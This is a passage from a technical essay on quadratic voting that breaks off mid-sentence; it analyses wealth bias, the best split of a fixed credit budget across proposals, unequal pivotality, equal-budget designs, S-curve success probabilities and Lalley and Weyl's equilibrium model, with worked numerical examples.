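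### When votes cost real money

A valuation in dollars depends on how much a person cares and on how much a dollar matters to her. Suppose ten rich residents would each gain 10 units of wellbeing from a marina, and ninety poorer residents would each lose 5. If a dollar is worth a tenth of a unit to the rich and a whole unit to the others, each rich resident would be willing to pay $100 for the marina, or $1,000 in all, and each of the others $5 to stop it, or $450 in all. Quadratic voting would approve the marina, which majority rule would reject by 90 to 10, even though the marina does more than four times as much harm as good.

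The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher pressed this objection in 2017. The bias matters when rich and poor tend to disagree. If both groups are equally likely to be on either side, the extra votes of the rich largely cancel out. Laurence and Sher also object on grounds of legitimacy, because they think citizens should have equal opportunities to influence political decisions whatever the results. Lalley and Weyl cite them when conceding that the use of real money may be unjust. The uniqueness theorem does not answer these objections, because it assumes that the currency used to buy votes is fairly distributed at the start and that the best outcome is the one with the highest total value in that currency.

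One of Posner and Weyl's replies is that the rich could never use quadratic voting to take money from the poor. In their example, a law would take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. They argue that no rich person would pay more than $49, enough for seven votes, while the fifty poor people for each rich one could buy half a vote each for 25 cents and win by 25 to 7. But this compares the most the rich would pay with an amount the poor merely could pay. According to the formula, the rich person buys 25p votes and the fifty poor people buy p/2 each, which also comes to 25p. The vote is a tie because the gains and losses add up to zero. The cost of administering the law would tip the vote against it, but if voting were even slightly inconvenient, the poor might stay home and the law could pass.

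Another reply is that the squared price limits how many votes even a very rich person can buy. Posner and Weyl calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire and former Italian prime minister, could have bought 50,000 votes for €2.5 billion, less than 0.2% of the votes in an Italian general election. That percentage assumes that other people buy about one vote each. If thirty million voters followed the formula and bought a thousandth of a vote each, they would have only 30,000 votes in total, fewer than Berlusconi's 50,000. The reply therefore depends on ordinary people buying far more votes than their chance of affecting the result would justify.

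Posner and Weyl's argument is stronger when they compare the rule with existing politics. Rich people already buy influence through donations and lobbying, and under quadratic voting their payments would at least go back to the other voters. This supports the rule as an improvement on a flawed system, but it does not answer the marina example.

They also suggest scaling the price of votes to the voter's income. In the marina example, suppose the rich have ten times the income of the others and pay 10v² dollars for v votes, while the others pay v². Each rich resident then buys 5p votes and each poorer one buys 2.5p, so the marina loses by 225p to 50p. If the value of a dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their income, this price makes votes proportional to the proposal's effect on each voter's wellbeing.

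Their other suggestion, giving every voter an equal allowance of artificial currency, removes the influence of wealth on the vote. If the credits expire, however, v = pu/2 no longer gives the best number of votes, because the voter has to weigh each proposal against the others.

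## Several proposals and one budget: the best split

Suppose a town gives each resident 100 credits for one ballot with three proposals: a park, a library and a bus shelter. The credits expire when voting closes. One resident values the park at 8, the library at 4 and the shelter at 1. Only the ratios between these numbers affect how she splits her credits.

To find her best split, she needs to compare what one more credit would gain her on each proposal. If she already has v votes on a proposal, another vote takes about 2v credits and gains her pu, so one more credit gains her about pu/(2v).

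Suppose p is the same for all three proposals and she starts from an even split, with about 5.8 votes on each. One more credit is then worth eight times as much to her on the park as on the shelter, so she should move credits from the shelter to the park. As she does, the value of another credit falls for the park and rises for the shelter. Her split is best when another credit would be worth the same to her on every proposal.

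### Solving for the votes

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this rule into a formula. It treats each credit as if it had a price, λ (the Greek letter lambda), and finds the price at which the voter would choose to spend exactly her budget, B. Let pᵣ, uᵣ and vᵣ stand for the pivotality, valuation and votes on proposal r. The voter then maximises

p₁u₁v₁ + p₂u₂v₂ + … − λ(v₁² + v₂² + … − B).

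At the best split, a tiny change in any one vᵣ makes no difference to this total. The gain from a little more voting, pᵣuᵣ, must therefore equal its cost at the price λ:

pᵣuᵣ = 2λvᵣ, so vᵣ = pᵣuᵣ/(2λ).

Votes are thus proportional to pivotality times valuation. The budget determines the scale. If S stands for (p₁u₁)² + (p₂u₂)² + …, squaring each vᵣ and adding the squares gives S/(4λ²), which must equal B. Hence 2λ = √(S/B), and

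vᵣ = pᵣuᵣ × √(B/S).

As long as each pᵣ is a fixed number, this is the voter's best split. If all the pᵣ are equal, p appears once in front of the root and once, inverted, within it, so it cancels:

vᵣ = uᵣ × √(B/(u₁² + u₂² + …)).

Dimitri derives this closed form. The resident's squared valuations add up to 64 + 16 + 1 = 81, so she multiplies each valuation by √(100/81) = 10/9. She casts 8.89 votes for the park, 4.44 for the library and 1.11 for the shelter, which cost 79.0, 19.8 and 1.2 credits.

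The resident cares eight times as much about the park as about the shelter but spends 64 times as many credits on it. Moderate errors in the split reduce the expected gain from her votes only slightly. A voter might easily divide her credits, instead of her votes, in proportion to her valuations. The resident would then spend about 62, 31 and 8 credits and lose 2.5% of the expected gain. Putting everything on the park would lose her 11%, and an even split would lose her 17%.

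Dimitri points out that a voter's votes equal her valuations if her budget equals the sum of the squared valuations. With 81 credits, the resident would cast 8, 4 and 1 votes. A neighbour with the same budget and valuations of 80, 40 and 10 would cast the same votes.

### What one more credit is worth

Economists call λ the shadow price of the budget, meaning the amount one more credit would add to the voter's expected gain. If each vote adds 1 percentage point, the resident's expected gain is 0.01 × (8 × 8.89 + 4 × 4.44 + 1 × 1.11), or 0.9. The formula gives λ = 0.0045, which matches the rise to about 0.9045 if she has 101 credits instead of 100. With 400 credits, she would cast twice as many votes on every proposal and gain 1.8, but one more credit would then add only half as much as it did at 100.

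The shadow price also links this problem to the one in which votes cost money. A voter who pays in money follows the rule pu = 2v, which is the same condition with λ fixed at 1, because an unspent dollar is still worth a dollar to her. Her spending therefore changes with p, whereas with credits that expire, her spending is fixed and λ changes with p instead.

A common p cancels out because the resident can spend her credits only on these proposals. If the electorate grows until each vote is a thousandth as likely to matter, a voter who pays in money buys a thousandth as many votes. The resident still casts 8.89, 4.44 and 1.11, because every use of her credits has lost value in the same proportion. For the same reason, disagreement about p does less harm when budgets are fixed. If a proposal's opponents think every race on the ballot is twice as close as its supporters think, they buy twice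 as many votes when they pay in money, but their split of a fixed budget doesn't change.

A small p can still keep people from voting, as it can when votes cost money, but those who do vote spend all their credits instead of buying tiny fractions of a vote.

### When votes count for more on one proposal than on another

Dimitri says that assuming the same p for all voters is not a strong assumption, since p has no effect on the best split. That is correct when p differs only between voters, but his formula also assumes that p is the same for every proposal. Suppose the library vote is close, so a vote for the library changes its chances three times as much as a vote on either of the other proposals would change theirs. The resident still values the proposals at 8, 4 and 1, but her best split is now proportional to 8, 12 and 1.

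| Proposal | Valuation | Votes, equal p | Credits | Votes, library p three times as high | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 8 | 8.89 | 79.0 | 5.53 | 30.6 |
| Library | 4 | 4.44 | 19.8 | 8.30 | 68.9 |
| Bus shelter | 1 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Anyone who took her votes as a measure of her valuations would think she cared one and a half times as much about the library as the park, when she actually cares half as much. A split reveals a voter's valuations only if she thinks a vote is equally likely to change the result on every proposal.

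Threefold differences in p may not be unusual. Suppose a voter's uncertainty about the other voters' margin follows a bell curve of the same width on two proposals, but she expects a tie on one and a margin of one and a half standard deviations on the other. Her vote is then about three times as likely to matter on the proposal she expects to be tied. Organisers who use quadratic voting to set priorities should be especially careful about these differences, because they interpret the totals as well as the winners. A Colorado legislator who was sure that the equal pay bill would rank near the top had a reason to spend her tokens on bills whose rank was less certain.

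If organisers knew the relative pivotality of each proposal, they could correct for it by dividing each proposal's votes by that number. In the table, dividing 8.30 by 3 gives 2.77, which restores the 8 to 4 to 1 ratio between 5.53, 2.77 and 0.69. But the correction depends on each voter's own belief about p, which organisers do not observe.

Pivotality can also change with the number of votes she casts herself. Dimitri's general formula covers this case by replacing the fixed pᵣ with the slope of the success probability, Pᵣ′(vᵣ), which is how fast her chance is rising at the number of votes she has:

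vᵣ = uᵣPᵣ′(vᵣ) × √(B/S), where S now adds up the squares of all the uᵣPᵣ′(vᵣ).

The best split satisfies this equation, but the votes now appear on both sides, so finding the numbers usually takes trial and error or a computer. The equation implies that she casts more votes on one proposal than on another exactly when uᵣPᵣ′(vᵣ) is larger there. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and two proposals worth 8 and 4 to her, others cast 10 votes on each proposal, and her chance on each equals her share of all the votes cast on it. With a fixed p, she would cast 8.94 and 4.47 votes. In the share model, she casts about 8.26 and 5.63, because each extra vote on a proposal adds less to her chance than the one before. She therefore casts only about 1.5 times as many votes on the proposal she values twice as much.

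### Why a flat price would not produce a split

If v votes cost v credits instead of v², the resident has 100 votes to distribute. If p is the same for every proposal, each vote adds 8p to her expected gain on the park, 4p on the library and p on the shelter, however many she has already placed there. She should put all 100 on the park, even if the library were worth 7.9 to her, so her ballot would show only which proposal she cares about most. Tideman and Plassmann credit Dennis Mueller with explaining why ordinary point voting almost always has this effect.

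The loss of information can produce bad results. Suppose sixty people value a library at 8 and a park at 7, while ten others care only about stopping the park and would each lose 8 if it passed. If everyone has 100 credits and each vote costs one credit, the sixty put all their votes on the library. The ten then defeat the park by 1,000 votes to none, although its supporters would gain 420 in total and its opponents would lose 80. No supporter could change this result alone. Under quadratic voting with the same credits, each supporter casts 6.59 votes for the park and each opponent casts 10 against it, so it passes by about 395 to 100.

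Economists have proposed several rules that let voters shift votes between decisions at a flat rate. Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella introduced in 2005, give each voter a stock of votes to use over a series of decisions. Rafael Hortala-Vallve's qualitative voting lets voters distribute a fixed number of votes across issues. Lalley and Weyl describe both as resembling quadratic voting with a linear cost and say that they lead to dictatorship by the most intense voters. That claim is too strong if everyone has the same stock, because no single voter can then outvote the rest. Each proposal instead goes to the side with more people who care about it more than any other proposal, which can still be the wrong side, as with the park.

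Storable votes can also avoid the problem by limiting which votes a voter can move. For large elections, Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, recommend giving each voter one regular vote in every election and one bonus vote to use in any of them. The sixty would cast their regular votes for the park and their bonus votes for the library, and the park would pass by 60 to 20. The bonus vote cannot show how much more a voter cares about her favourite, but voters may find the rule easier to use than a quadratic budget.

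The case for concentrating votes also depends on p being constant. In a small committee, a member who already has enough votes to win one decision gains nothing by adding more, so she may do best to split her votes even at a flat price.

### Whole votes and leftover credits

If organisers allow only whole votes, the voter can build her ballot one vote at a time. The nth vote on a proposal costs 2n − 1 credits and adds pu, so its gain per credit is pu/(2n − 1). At each step she buys the vote with the highest gain per credit.

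When p is the same for every proposal, the resident can leave it out and compare u/(2n − 1). Her first vote for the park scores 8, her first for the library 4, and her second for the park 8/3, or 2.67. She buys them in that order and continues until she has nine votes for the park, four for the library and one for the shelter. These cost 81 + 16 + 1 = 98 credits. A fifth vote for the library comes next, but it costs 9 credits and she has 2 left. Her ballot is worth 89p, compared with 90p if she could buy fractional votes.

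Leftover credits can make this method inexact. For example, a voter may have 10 credits and value each vote at 4 on one proposal and 3 on another. If she always buys the vote with the highest gain per credit, she ends up with two votes on each proposal, worth 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 14, and 2 credits left over, which is too few for another vote. Three votes on the first proposal and one on the second would use all 10 credits and be worth 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15. The third vote on the first proposal has a lower gain per credit than the second vote on the other, but it uses all 5 credits she has left at that point instead of only 3.

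If the step-by-step method uses the whole budget, no other split is better. If credits are left over, the voter loses at most the number of leftover credits times the gain per credit of the next vote on her list. For the voter with 10 credits, this limit is 2 × 4/5 = 1.6, and her actual loss is 1. For the resident, the limit is 2 × 4/9, or about 0.9. Since that is less than 1 and every whole-vote ballot is worth a whole number of p to her, no ballot within her budget beats 89.

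Rounding the formula's answer is quicker but less reliable. It works for the resident, since 8.89, 4.44 and 1.11 round to nine, four and one. But the voter with 10 credits would ideally cast 2.53 and 1.90 votes, which round to three and two and would use 13 credits, exceeding the budget.

When votes must be whole numbers, people with different valuations can also end up casting the same ballot. In Dimitri's example, a user spends 15 credits to cast one, one, two and three votes on four proposals. If she values the one-vote proposals at 1 each and the two-vote proposal at 2, this ballot is her best choice whether she values the remaining proposal at 2.1 or 4.6. A larger budget reduces the problem because each step is then smaller relative to her total. A long ballot has the opposite effect. With 100 tokens and 107 bills, for example, nobody could cast even one whole vote on every bill.

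### What equal budgets do to the result

When votes cost money and everyone has the same p, the side with more at stake wins. Equal budgets change this, because a person who cares a lot about everything on the ballot has no more credits than one who cares only a little. With equal budgets, a voter's votes on each proposal equal her valuation of it times √B, divided by the square root of the sum of her squared valuations. Mathematicians call that square root the length of her list of valuations, since it extends the rule for the diagonal of a rectangle.

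Suppose Alice values a cycle lane at 9 and a playground at 12, while Bob would lose 4 from the cycle lane and gain 3 from the playground. The length of Alice's value vector is √(81 + 144) = 15, and the length of Bob's is √(16 + 9) = 5. With 100 credits each, Alice casts six votes for the cycle lane and eight for the playground, while Bob casts eight against the cycle lane and six for the playground. The playground passes. The cycle lane fails by 8 votes to 6, even though Alice would gain 9 from it and Bob would lose only 4. If both paid in money and perceived the same p, Alice would outvote Bob on the lane by a ratio of 9 to 4.

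The lane's result can also depend on the other proposals on the ballot. If a sports hall is added that Bob values at 12 and Alice does not care about, Bob's length rises to √(16 + 9 + 144) = 13. He now casts only 3.08 votes against the cycle lane, which passes by 6 to 3.08 even though neither voter has changed their mind about it. Whoever chooses the proposals can therefore influence the outcome of one by adding or removing another.

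These distortions are smaller if people on both sides of a proposal have about the same overall stake in the ballot. If everyone's length is the same, the division doesn't affect the result. Distortions are more likely when a ballot matters much more to one group than to everyone else. If every proposal concerns flood defences, for example, residents beside the river may stand to lose their homes while people on the hill care mainly about how the walls look, yet each person has 100 credits.

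### The case for equal credits

One defence of equal credits uses Lalley and Weyl's standard, under which the best outcome has the highest total value measured in fairly distributed credits. Dividing a voter's valuation by their shadow price, λ, converts it into credits. If each vote adds 1 percentage point, λ is 0.0075 for Alice and 0.0025 for Bob, so the cycle lane is worth 1,200 credits to Alice and its defeat is worth 1,600 to Bob. By this standard the lane should fail, and it does.

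The calculation shows that the defence is consistent, but it assumes that equal credits are fair. Whether they are depends on why Alice's valuations are larger than Bob's. If the valuations are in dollars and Alice is rich, she may be willing to pay three times as much as Bob for anything that matters equally to both. Dividing by length then removes the advantage of her wealth. If she and Bob are equally rich and the ballot affects her life three times as much, dividing by length discards a difference that a fair decision should take into account. The votes are the same in both cases, so organisers cannot tell from them which case applies.

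Equal credit budgets are easier to defend when voters spend them over many decisions, as in Lalley and Weyl's model, than when they spend them on a single short ballot. A person may have far more at stake than her neighbour in one ballot about floods, but the difference in their stakes is likely to be smaller over decades of decisions about schools, roads, taxes and floods.

Equal budgets also have an advantage that does not depend on comparing Alice's gains with Bob's. If all voters agree on the p of each proposal, dividing by length gives each voter a personal weight that is the same for every proposal. The results then maximise a weighted total of everyone's gains, so no other combination of passed and failed proposals could make one voter better off without making another worse off. Economists call this Pareto efficiency. Alice would like the cycle lane to pass too, but Bob would lose.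 They could both gain only through a deal outside the ballot, such as Alice paying Bob $6 to accept the lane, which would leave her $3 and him $2 better off.

### Equal budgets in related designs

Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme for choosing amounts of public goods has the same limit. Tideman and Plassmann explain that a citizen who uses her points well requests changes in proportion to how much she values a little more of each good. If another unit of parkland is worth 3 to her and another unit of library space is worth 4, she uses 100 points to request six more units of parkland and eight more of library space. The same condition applies to votes, but here her points change the amounts directly. She does not need to guess which decision will be close, so unequal pivotality does not distort her split.

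The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard test of efficiency in 1954: the amount of a public good is right when the dollar value of one more unit, added up over everyone, equals its cost. Tideman and Plassmann point out that Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme passes the equivalent test in points. It passes the test in dollars only if a point has the same dollar value for everyone, and a government is unlikely to know enough to arrange that. They conclude that the scheme is efficient in Samuelson's sense only by chance.

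They nevertheless defend equal points, because it is much easier for a government to hand out points equally than to make the distribution of wealth fair. If all the goods are public and the community produces them from resources it already has, wealth does not affect the result. Letting people trade points for private goods would remove some of the inefficiency, but wealth would then affect the result again.

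In 2017, the economist Daniel Benjamin and three co-authors compared quadratic voting with a related method called normalised gradient addition. In this method, each participant states the direction in which she would like a set of policies to move, for example mostly towards more parkland and slightly towards lower taxes. The organiser scales every request to the same length, adds the requests together and moves the policies accordingly. This is the same as quadratic voting with equal budgets if votes change policies by small amounts instead of deciding yes-or-no questions, because equal budgets give every voter the same sum of squared votes and therefore a request of the same length.

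A single small step changes little, but a large one may go beyond the range in which the participants' stated directions still apply. Repeating small steps avoids both problems but gives people a reason to misstate their wishes early on to influence later rounds. In small groups, such strategies can lead to a result that is not Pareto efficient. For yes-or-no proposals, too, economists knew much less in 2017 about quadratic voting with equal budgets than about the version with money. The efficiency argument for Alice and Bob assumes that voters take p as given, and nobody had yet shown that a similar result holds when voters respond to one another strategically.

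Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016), in *Quadratic Election Law*, apply equal budgets on the largest scale. They propose that US citizens receive an allowance of artificial currency at the age of 18 and further amounts at intervals. Citizens could spend it on referendums and on local and national elections, paying the square of the number of votes they cast in each. Posner and Stephanopoulos think this version would raise few of the constitutional problems that voting with real money would. Courts have already upheld cumulative voting, in which voters distribute a fixed number of votes among candidates at a flat rate and so have a reason to give them all to one candidate.

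Posner and Stephanopoulos also expect quadratic voting to make gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party, less effective. A party that draws a district with a narrow majority of its own supporters could lose it whenever the other side cared more. Minorities could win some contests they care greatly about in districts where they are outnumbered, but they could also lose some in districts where they are the majority. These are predictions about a system no country has tried, and Posner and Stephanopoulos leave open how often to replenish the allowance and how long unspent currency would last.

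Pivotality, the chance that a vote decides the outcome, would also differ greatly between the elections that share such a budget. Suppose a voter cares a thousand times as much about who becomes president as about who becomes mayor, but a vote is ten thousand times as likely to decide the mayor's race. Pivotality times valuation is then ten times as high for the mayor's race, so she should cast ten times as many votes in it and spend a hundred times as much of her budget on it. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all cast fewer votes for president by a similar factor, and the candidate with more support could still win. But a minority who overestimated their chance of deciding the presidency, or who enjoyed voting for president, would have far more influence than their numbers or stakes would justify.

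## When the first-order condition picks the wrong point

When a little more voting would gain a voter exactly what it costs, her net gain is neither rising nor falling. It may be at a maximum, but it may also be at a minimum, or at a local maximum with a higher one at a larger number of votes. To tell which, she also needs to know how her net gain curves.

With one proposal and votes that cost money, she maximises uP(v) − v². The slope of this curve is uP′(v) − 2v, and the first-order condition sets it to zero. The slope itself changes at the rate

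uP″(v) − 2,

where P″ is the second derivative of her success probability, the rate at which the effect of a further vote grows or shrinks. At a peak the slope passes from positive to negative, so this rate cannot be positive there. That gives the second-order condition, uP″(v) ≤ 2. The price of a further vote rises by 2 with each vote she has, and the condition requires that the gain from a further vote rise no faster than that. If uP″(v) is strictly below 2 at a point of zero slope, the point is a local peak, higher than everything close to it.

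If P is a straight line, P″ is zero and the second derivative of the net gain is −2 everywhere. The net gain therefore always curves downwards, so it has at most one point of zero slope, which is its maximum, and pu/2 is the unique best choice. A point of zero slope is also the unique best choice if P is concave, meaning that each further vote adds no more to her chance than the one before, because P″ is then zero or negative. Dimitri assumes a strictly concave success probability before deriving his general formula. That assumption excludes the straight line he goes on to use, but the formula still gives the best choice there because the squared price makes the net gain curve downwards even when P is straight.

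### The test with several proposals

A voter with a fixed budget can only move votes between proposals, so a test for her split should ignore changes that would exceed her budget. If she changes her votes by small amounts d₁, d₂ and so on, her spending stays the same, to a first approximation, when v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … = 0. Ananthasuresh calls such changes feasible perturbations in *Sufficient conditions for Finite-variable Constrained Minimization*, a lecture for engineers.

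The quantity to examine is the Lagrangian, the expected gain minus λ times the credits spent. Its second derivatives form a matrix, with uᵣPᵣ″(vᵣ) − 2λ on the diagonal for each proposal r and zeros elsewhere. A split that satisfies the first-order condition is a local peak if

(u₁P₁″ − 2λ)d₁² + (u₂P₂″ − 2λ)d₂² + … < 0

for every affordable change other than no change at all. Cliff, in *Constrained Optimization*, states the same test for minima, with the sign reversed. With two proposals, the only affordable changes are multiples of d₁ = v₂ and d₂ = −v₁. One of the two terms may then be positive, as long as the other outweighs it.

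When every P is a straight line, each diagonal entry is −2λ, so the closed-form split satisfies the second-order condition. If every vote had the same price, the −2λ term would disappear and the problem would be linear, so the voter would put everything on one proposal.

### A faulty proof with a correct conclusion

Kovalchuk and colleagues use second derivatives to argue that any solution of the first-order equations is the best split in their share-of-votes model. They add a border to the matrix, an extra row and column for the budget. With two proposals, and with k₁ and k₂ standing for positive numbers, the rows are

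(−k₁, 0, −2v₁), (0, −k₂, −2v₂) and (−2v₁, −2v₂, 0).

In their proof, they call this matrix negative definite. A matrix is negative definite if multiplying it on both sides by any list of numbers that aren't all zero gives a negative result. Multiplying this matrix on both sides by (0, 0, 1) gives its bottom right entry, which is 0, so it isn't negative definite. The same argument rules out any matrix with a zero on its diagonal.

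The determinant also shows that this matrix is not negative definite. It equals 4(k₁v₂² + k₂v₁²), which is positive, whereas a negative definite matrix with three rows has a negative determinant. But with two proposals, the bordered test for a maximum requires a positive determinant. The term in brackets measures the downward curvature along the only swap of votes the budget allows. The determinants that Kovalchuk and colleagues compute for more proposals also have the signs this test requires, so their calculation is usable, but they drew the wrong inference from it.

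Even the correct test only establishes a local peak. Concavity gives the stronger result they wanted, without any matrix. The voter's chance in their model, (v + a)/(v + b), has the second derivative

−2(b − a)/(v + b)³,

which is negative for any v of zero or more if somebody has voted against her, so that b is larger than a. Each proposal's contribution at the price λ, uP(v) − λv², is therefore concave, and the first-order condition finds its highest point. No other split can give a larger total of gain minus λ times spending. A rival split within the budget spends no more credits, so it cannot give a larger gain either.

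Kovalchuk and colleagues also allow negative votes, which can make the formula fail. If others cast five votes, all against a voter's side, and she casts six against her own side, the formula gives her a chance of (−6)/(−1), or 600%. Their proposition assumes a continuous function, which rules out budgets large enough for this.

The general principle is also known outside voting. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) proves that a learner who divides practice time among skills with diminishing returns has one best division. She may drop a skill if even its first hour is worth too little, whereas a quadratic voter with divisible votes never drops a proposal on which a small fraction of a vote would help.

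### An S-curve with two peaks

The S-curve of majority rule is not concave, because it steepens before it flattens. If the rivals' lead without her votes follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the voter's chance of winning with v votes is Φ(z), where z = (v − m)/σ and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. She maximises

uΦ((v − m)/σ) − v².

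The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, φ(z), so the first-order condition is (u/σ)φ(z) = 2v. The second derivative of her net gain is

−(u/σ²)zφ(z) − 2.

To find where this is largest, note that zφ(z) has the slope (1 − z²)φ(z), which is zero at z = 1 and z = −1. The first term peaks at z = −1, one standard deviation short of the expected lead, where it equals 0.242u/σ². The net gain is therefore concave everywhere if 0.242u/σ² is at most 2, or

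u ≤ 8.27σ².

The exact multiplier is 2√(2πe). If her valuation is below this limit, the first-order condition picks the right point whatever lead she expects. It also does so for any valuation if she expects a tie or a lead for her own side, because Φ is concave from its midpoint onwards. It can therefore pick the wrong point only if she expects to lose and her valuation is above the limit.

For a voter with σ = 1, m = 6 and u = 100, which is far above the limit of 8.27, the first-order condition becomes φ(v − 6) = v/50. This equation has three solutions.

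| Votes | Chance of winning | Cost | Net gain | Second derivative | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | almost 0% | almost 0 | almost 0 | −2 | local peak |
| 4.24 | 3.9% | 18.0 | −14 | +13 | minimum |
| 7.41 | 92.0% | 54.9 | 37 | −23 | best choice |

A voter who solved the first-order condition and cast 4.24 votes would spend 18 credits for a 4% chance, and would do better by casting slightly more or slightly fewer.

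She would also go wrong by deciding on one vote at a time. Her first four whole votes cost 16 credits and add only 2.3 credits to her expected gain, so she would decide against even the first. The next three cost 33 credits and add 82. Buying all seven leaves her 35 credits ahead, but she can see this only by comparing seven votes with none.

If the expected lead is 12, the first-order condition still has a solution beyond the lead, at 12.93 votes, and it passes the second-order test. But those votes cost 167 credits for an 82% chance of gaining 100, an expected net loss of about 85. The voter does better by buying no votes, or only the tiny fraction of a vote at the first peak. She could have ruled out 12.93 votes without this calculation, because nobody should spend more than u on votes, and with u = 100 that limits her to ten.

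Two peaks can both satisfy the second-order condition, so it doesn't show which one is higher. The voter has to calculate the net gain at each and choose the peak where it is larger.

### When the best vote jumps

The near peak is worth almost nothing when the rivals' expected lead is 6 or more. The far peak's value falls as the lead grows and reaches zero at a lead of about 8.2.

| Rivals' expected lead | Votes at the far peak | Chance of winning there | Net gain there | Best number of votes |
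|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.70 | 96% | 73 | 4.70 |
| 6 | 7.41 | 92% | 37 | 7.41 |
| 8.1 | 9.33 | 89% | 2 | 9.33 |
| 8.3 | 9.52 | 89% | −2 | almost 0 |
| 12 | 12.93 | 82% | −85 | almost 0 |

Up to the switch, she buys more votes as the rivals' lead grows, because she has further to go. Then an increase of 0.2 in the lead she expects, perhaps after one new poll, takes her from more than nine votes to almost none. Misjudging the lead slightly there makes little difference to her, since she values the two choices almost equally. It matters far more to everyone else, because her side's chance of winning drops from 89% to almost nothing.

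A small change in valuation can have the same effect. If the expected lead stays at 6, a voter with u = 58 should buy almost no votes and one with u = 59 should buy seven. Above that jump, votes hardly rise with valuation. A voter with u = 100 buys 7.4 and one with u = 200 buys 7.8. Voters in this position therefore don't buy votes in proportion to their valuations, although that proportionality is the main attraction of the squared price.

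Lalley and Weyl derive the rate at which votes respond to valuation. In the notation used here, it is

P′(v)/(2 − uP″(v)).

On a straight line this is p/2, the proportional rule. The denominator is the margin by which the second-order condition holds, so the response becomes steeper as that margin shrinks. (An earlier line in their proof omits the u in the denominator, but restoring it doesn't change the conclusion that people who care more buy more votes.) They also prove that if the number of votes in an equilibrium jumps at some valuation, uP″ must equal 2 somewhere between the lower number and the higher one.

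Lalley and Weyl's analysis of a voter on the losing extreme has the same structure as the example. If the expected margin against her is small enough, there are three stationary points: a peak at buying nothing, a peak at buying enough votes to overturn the result, and a minimum between them. They call a voter who chooses the second peak an extremist.

If the voter knows the rivals' lead exactly, the S-curve becomes a step, and she should buy just over m votes if m² is below u and none otherwise. With u = 100, she would try to overcome a known lead of up to ten votes, but with σ = 1 she gives up at 8.2 because she needs a safety margin and may still lose. Calculus can't find this choice on a step because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a voter at the bottom of such a step who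 is almost indifferent, knows that someone else cares strongly, and does best to cast no votes.

How common jumps might be depends on σ. If σ is 1,000 votes, the safe limit is a valuation of 8.27 million credits, and nearly everyone falls below it. In the earlier comparison of success models, where σ was 10, the limit is 827. But σ is measured in votes, not people. If a million voters each cast a thousandth of a vote, independently and with even odds for either side, the standard deviation of the total is only one vote, and a valuation of 100 is well above the limit. A large electorate therefore does not justify the straight-line model on its own, because σ also depends on how many votes people buy.

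### Putting everything on one contest

With a fixed budget, the S-curve can make a sensible-looking split the worst one available. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and two proposals worth 100 each to her. She expects a rival lead of eight votes on each, with σ = 1. By symmetry, an even split of 7.07 votes on each satisfies the first-order condition. It gives her an 18% chance of winning each proposal and an expected gain of 35. If she spends all her credits on one proposal, she gets ten votes, a 98% chance of winning it and an expected gain of 98.

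The even split fails the second-order test for a maximum. At 7.07 votes on each proposal, uP″ is about 24 and 2λ is about 3.7. Both diagonal entries, uP″ − 2λ, are therefore positive, so moving votes from either proposal to the other raises her expected gain.

The proposal she should spend her votes on may not be the one she cares about most. Suppose the first proposal is worth 100 credits to her and has an expected rival lead of 12 votes, while the second is worth 60 credits and has an expected rival lead of 8. The closed-form split for equal pivotality would put 8.57 votes on the first and 5.14 on the second, for an expected gain of less than 0.2 credits. Putting ten votes on the second alone would give her an expected gain of about 59 credits.

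Dimitri has a milder example with two users and two proposals. The stronger user has 13 credits and casts three votes on the first proposal and two on the second. The weaker user has 9 credits, values the proposals at 5 and 10, and wins the second by putting all three of her votes on it. She would also have won it with the proportional split of 1.34 and 2.68 votes, but concentrating her votes makes her win safer. Her opponent would need more than 9 credits to beat three votes, but only about 7.2 to beat 2.68.

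Political campaigns face a similar choice when they divide money and time among states. In *Sigmoidal Programming*, Udell and Boyd (2013) plot the states in Barack Obama's campaign by margin and electoral votes, and label some results "won by just enough" and others "wasted effort". A campaign gains no electoral votes from effort in a state it still loses, or from adding to a majority that is already secure.

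Finding the best allocation can be hard. When a voter knows every lead for certain, winning a contest with a lead of m costs just over m² credits, so she has to choose which contests to win. Suppose she has 100 credits. One contest is worth 50 and costs 36, while two others are worth 60 and cost 49 each. The first gives the best value per credit, but if she buys it she can afford only one of the others, for a total of 110. Winning the other two instead gives her 120. The number of combinations grows very quickly as the ballot gets longer.

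In *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, Udell and Boyd (2014) prove that maximizing a sum of S-curves under constraints is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. They also give an algorithm that finds nearly optimal answers, and it ran quickly on the practical problems they tried. It repeatedly replaces each S-curve with the lowest concave curve that never falls below it, because the resulting problem is easy to solve and its maximum is an upper limit on what any allocation could gain.

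If the voter has a single budget of credits, solving that easier problem once gives a result that falls short of the best by at most the largest gap between any one proposal's true curve and its concave replacement. That gap may be most of what the voter hoped to gain when there are only two proposals, but it is a small part of the total when there are fifty of similar importance.

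## When every voter chooses at once

A voter's best number of votes depends on p, but p depends on how many votes everyone else buys, and they face the same problem. In a complete theory, the value of p must lead people to buy the numbers of votes that produce that same value.

### Lalley and Weyl's model

In Lalley and Weyl's model, N people vote on one proposal and pay in money or in credits they could save. As described earlier, the model assumes independent valuations and smooths the outcome near a tie. It also limits how much anyone can have at stake.

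Lalley and Weyl look for a symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium. This is a rule, v(u), that gives the number of votes a person with valuation u buys. It is an equilibrium if no voter can gain by departing from it when she knows only her own valuation and everyone else follows the rule. Her success probability, P(v), is an average over everything the other valuations might be. The equilibrium rule must then satisfy

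uP′(v) = 2v,

the same first-order condition as for a single voter. The difference is that P now depends on the rule itself.

Even without knowing P, Lalley and Weyl can show that people who care more never buy fewer votes. Suppose a supporter with a valuation of 50 chooses v votes and one with a valuation of 80 chooses w. Each likes her own choice at least as much as the other's, so

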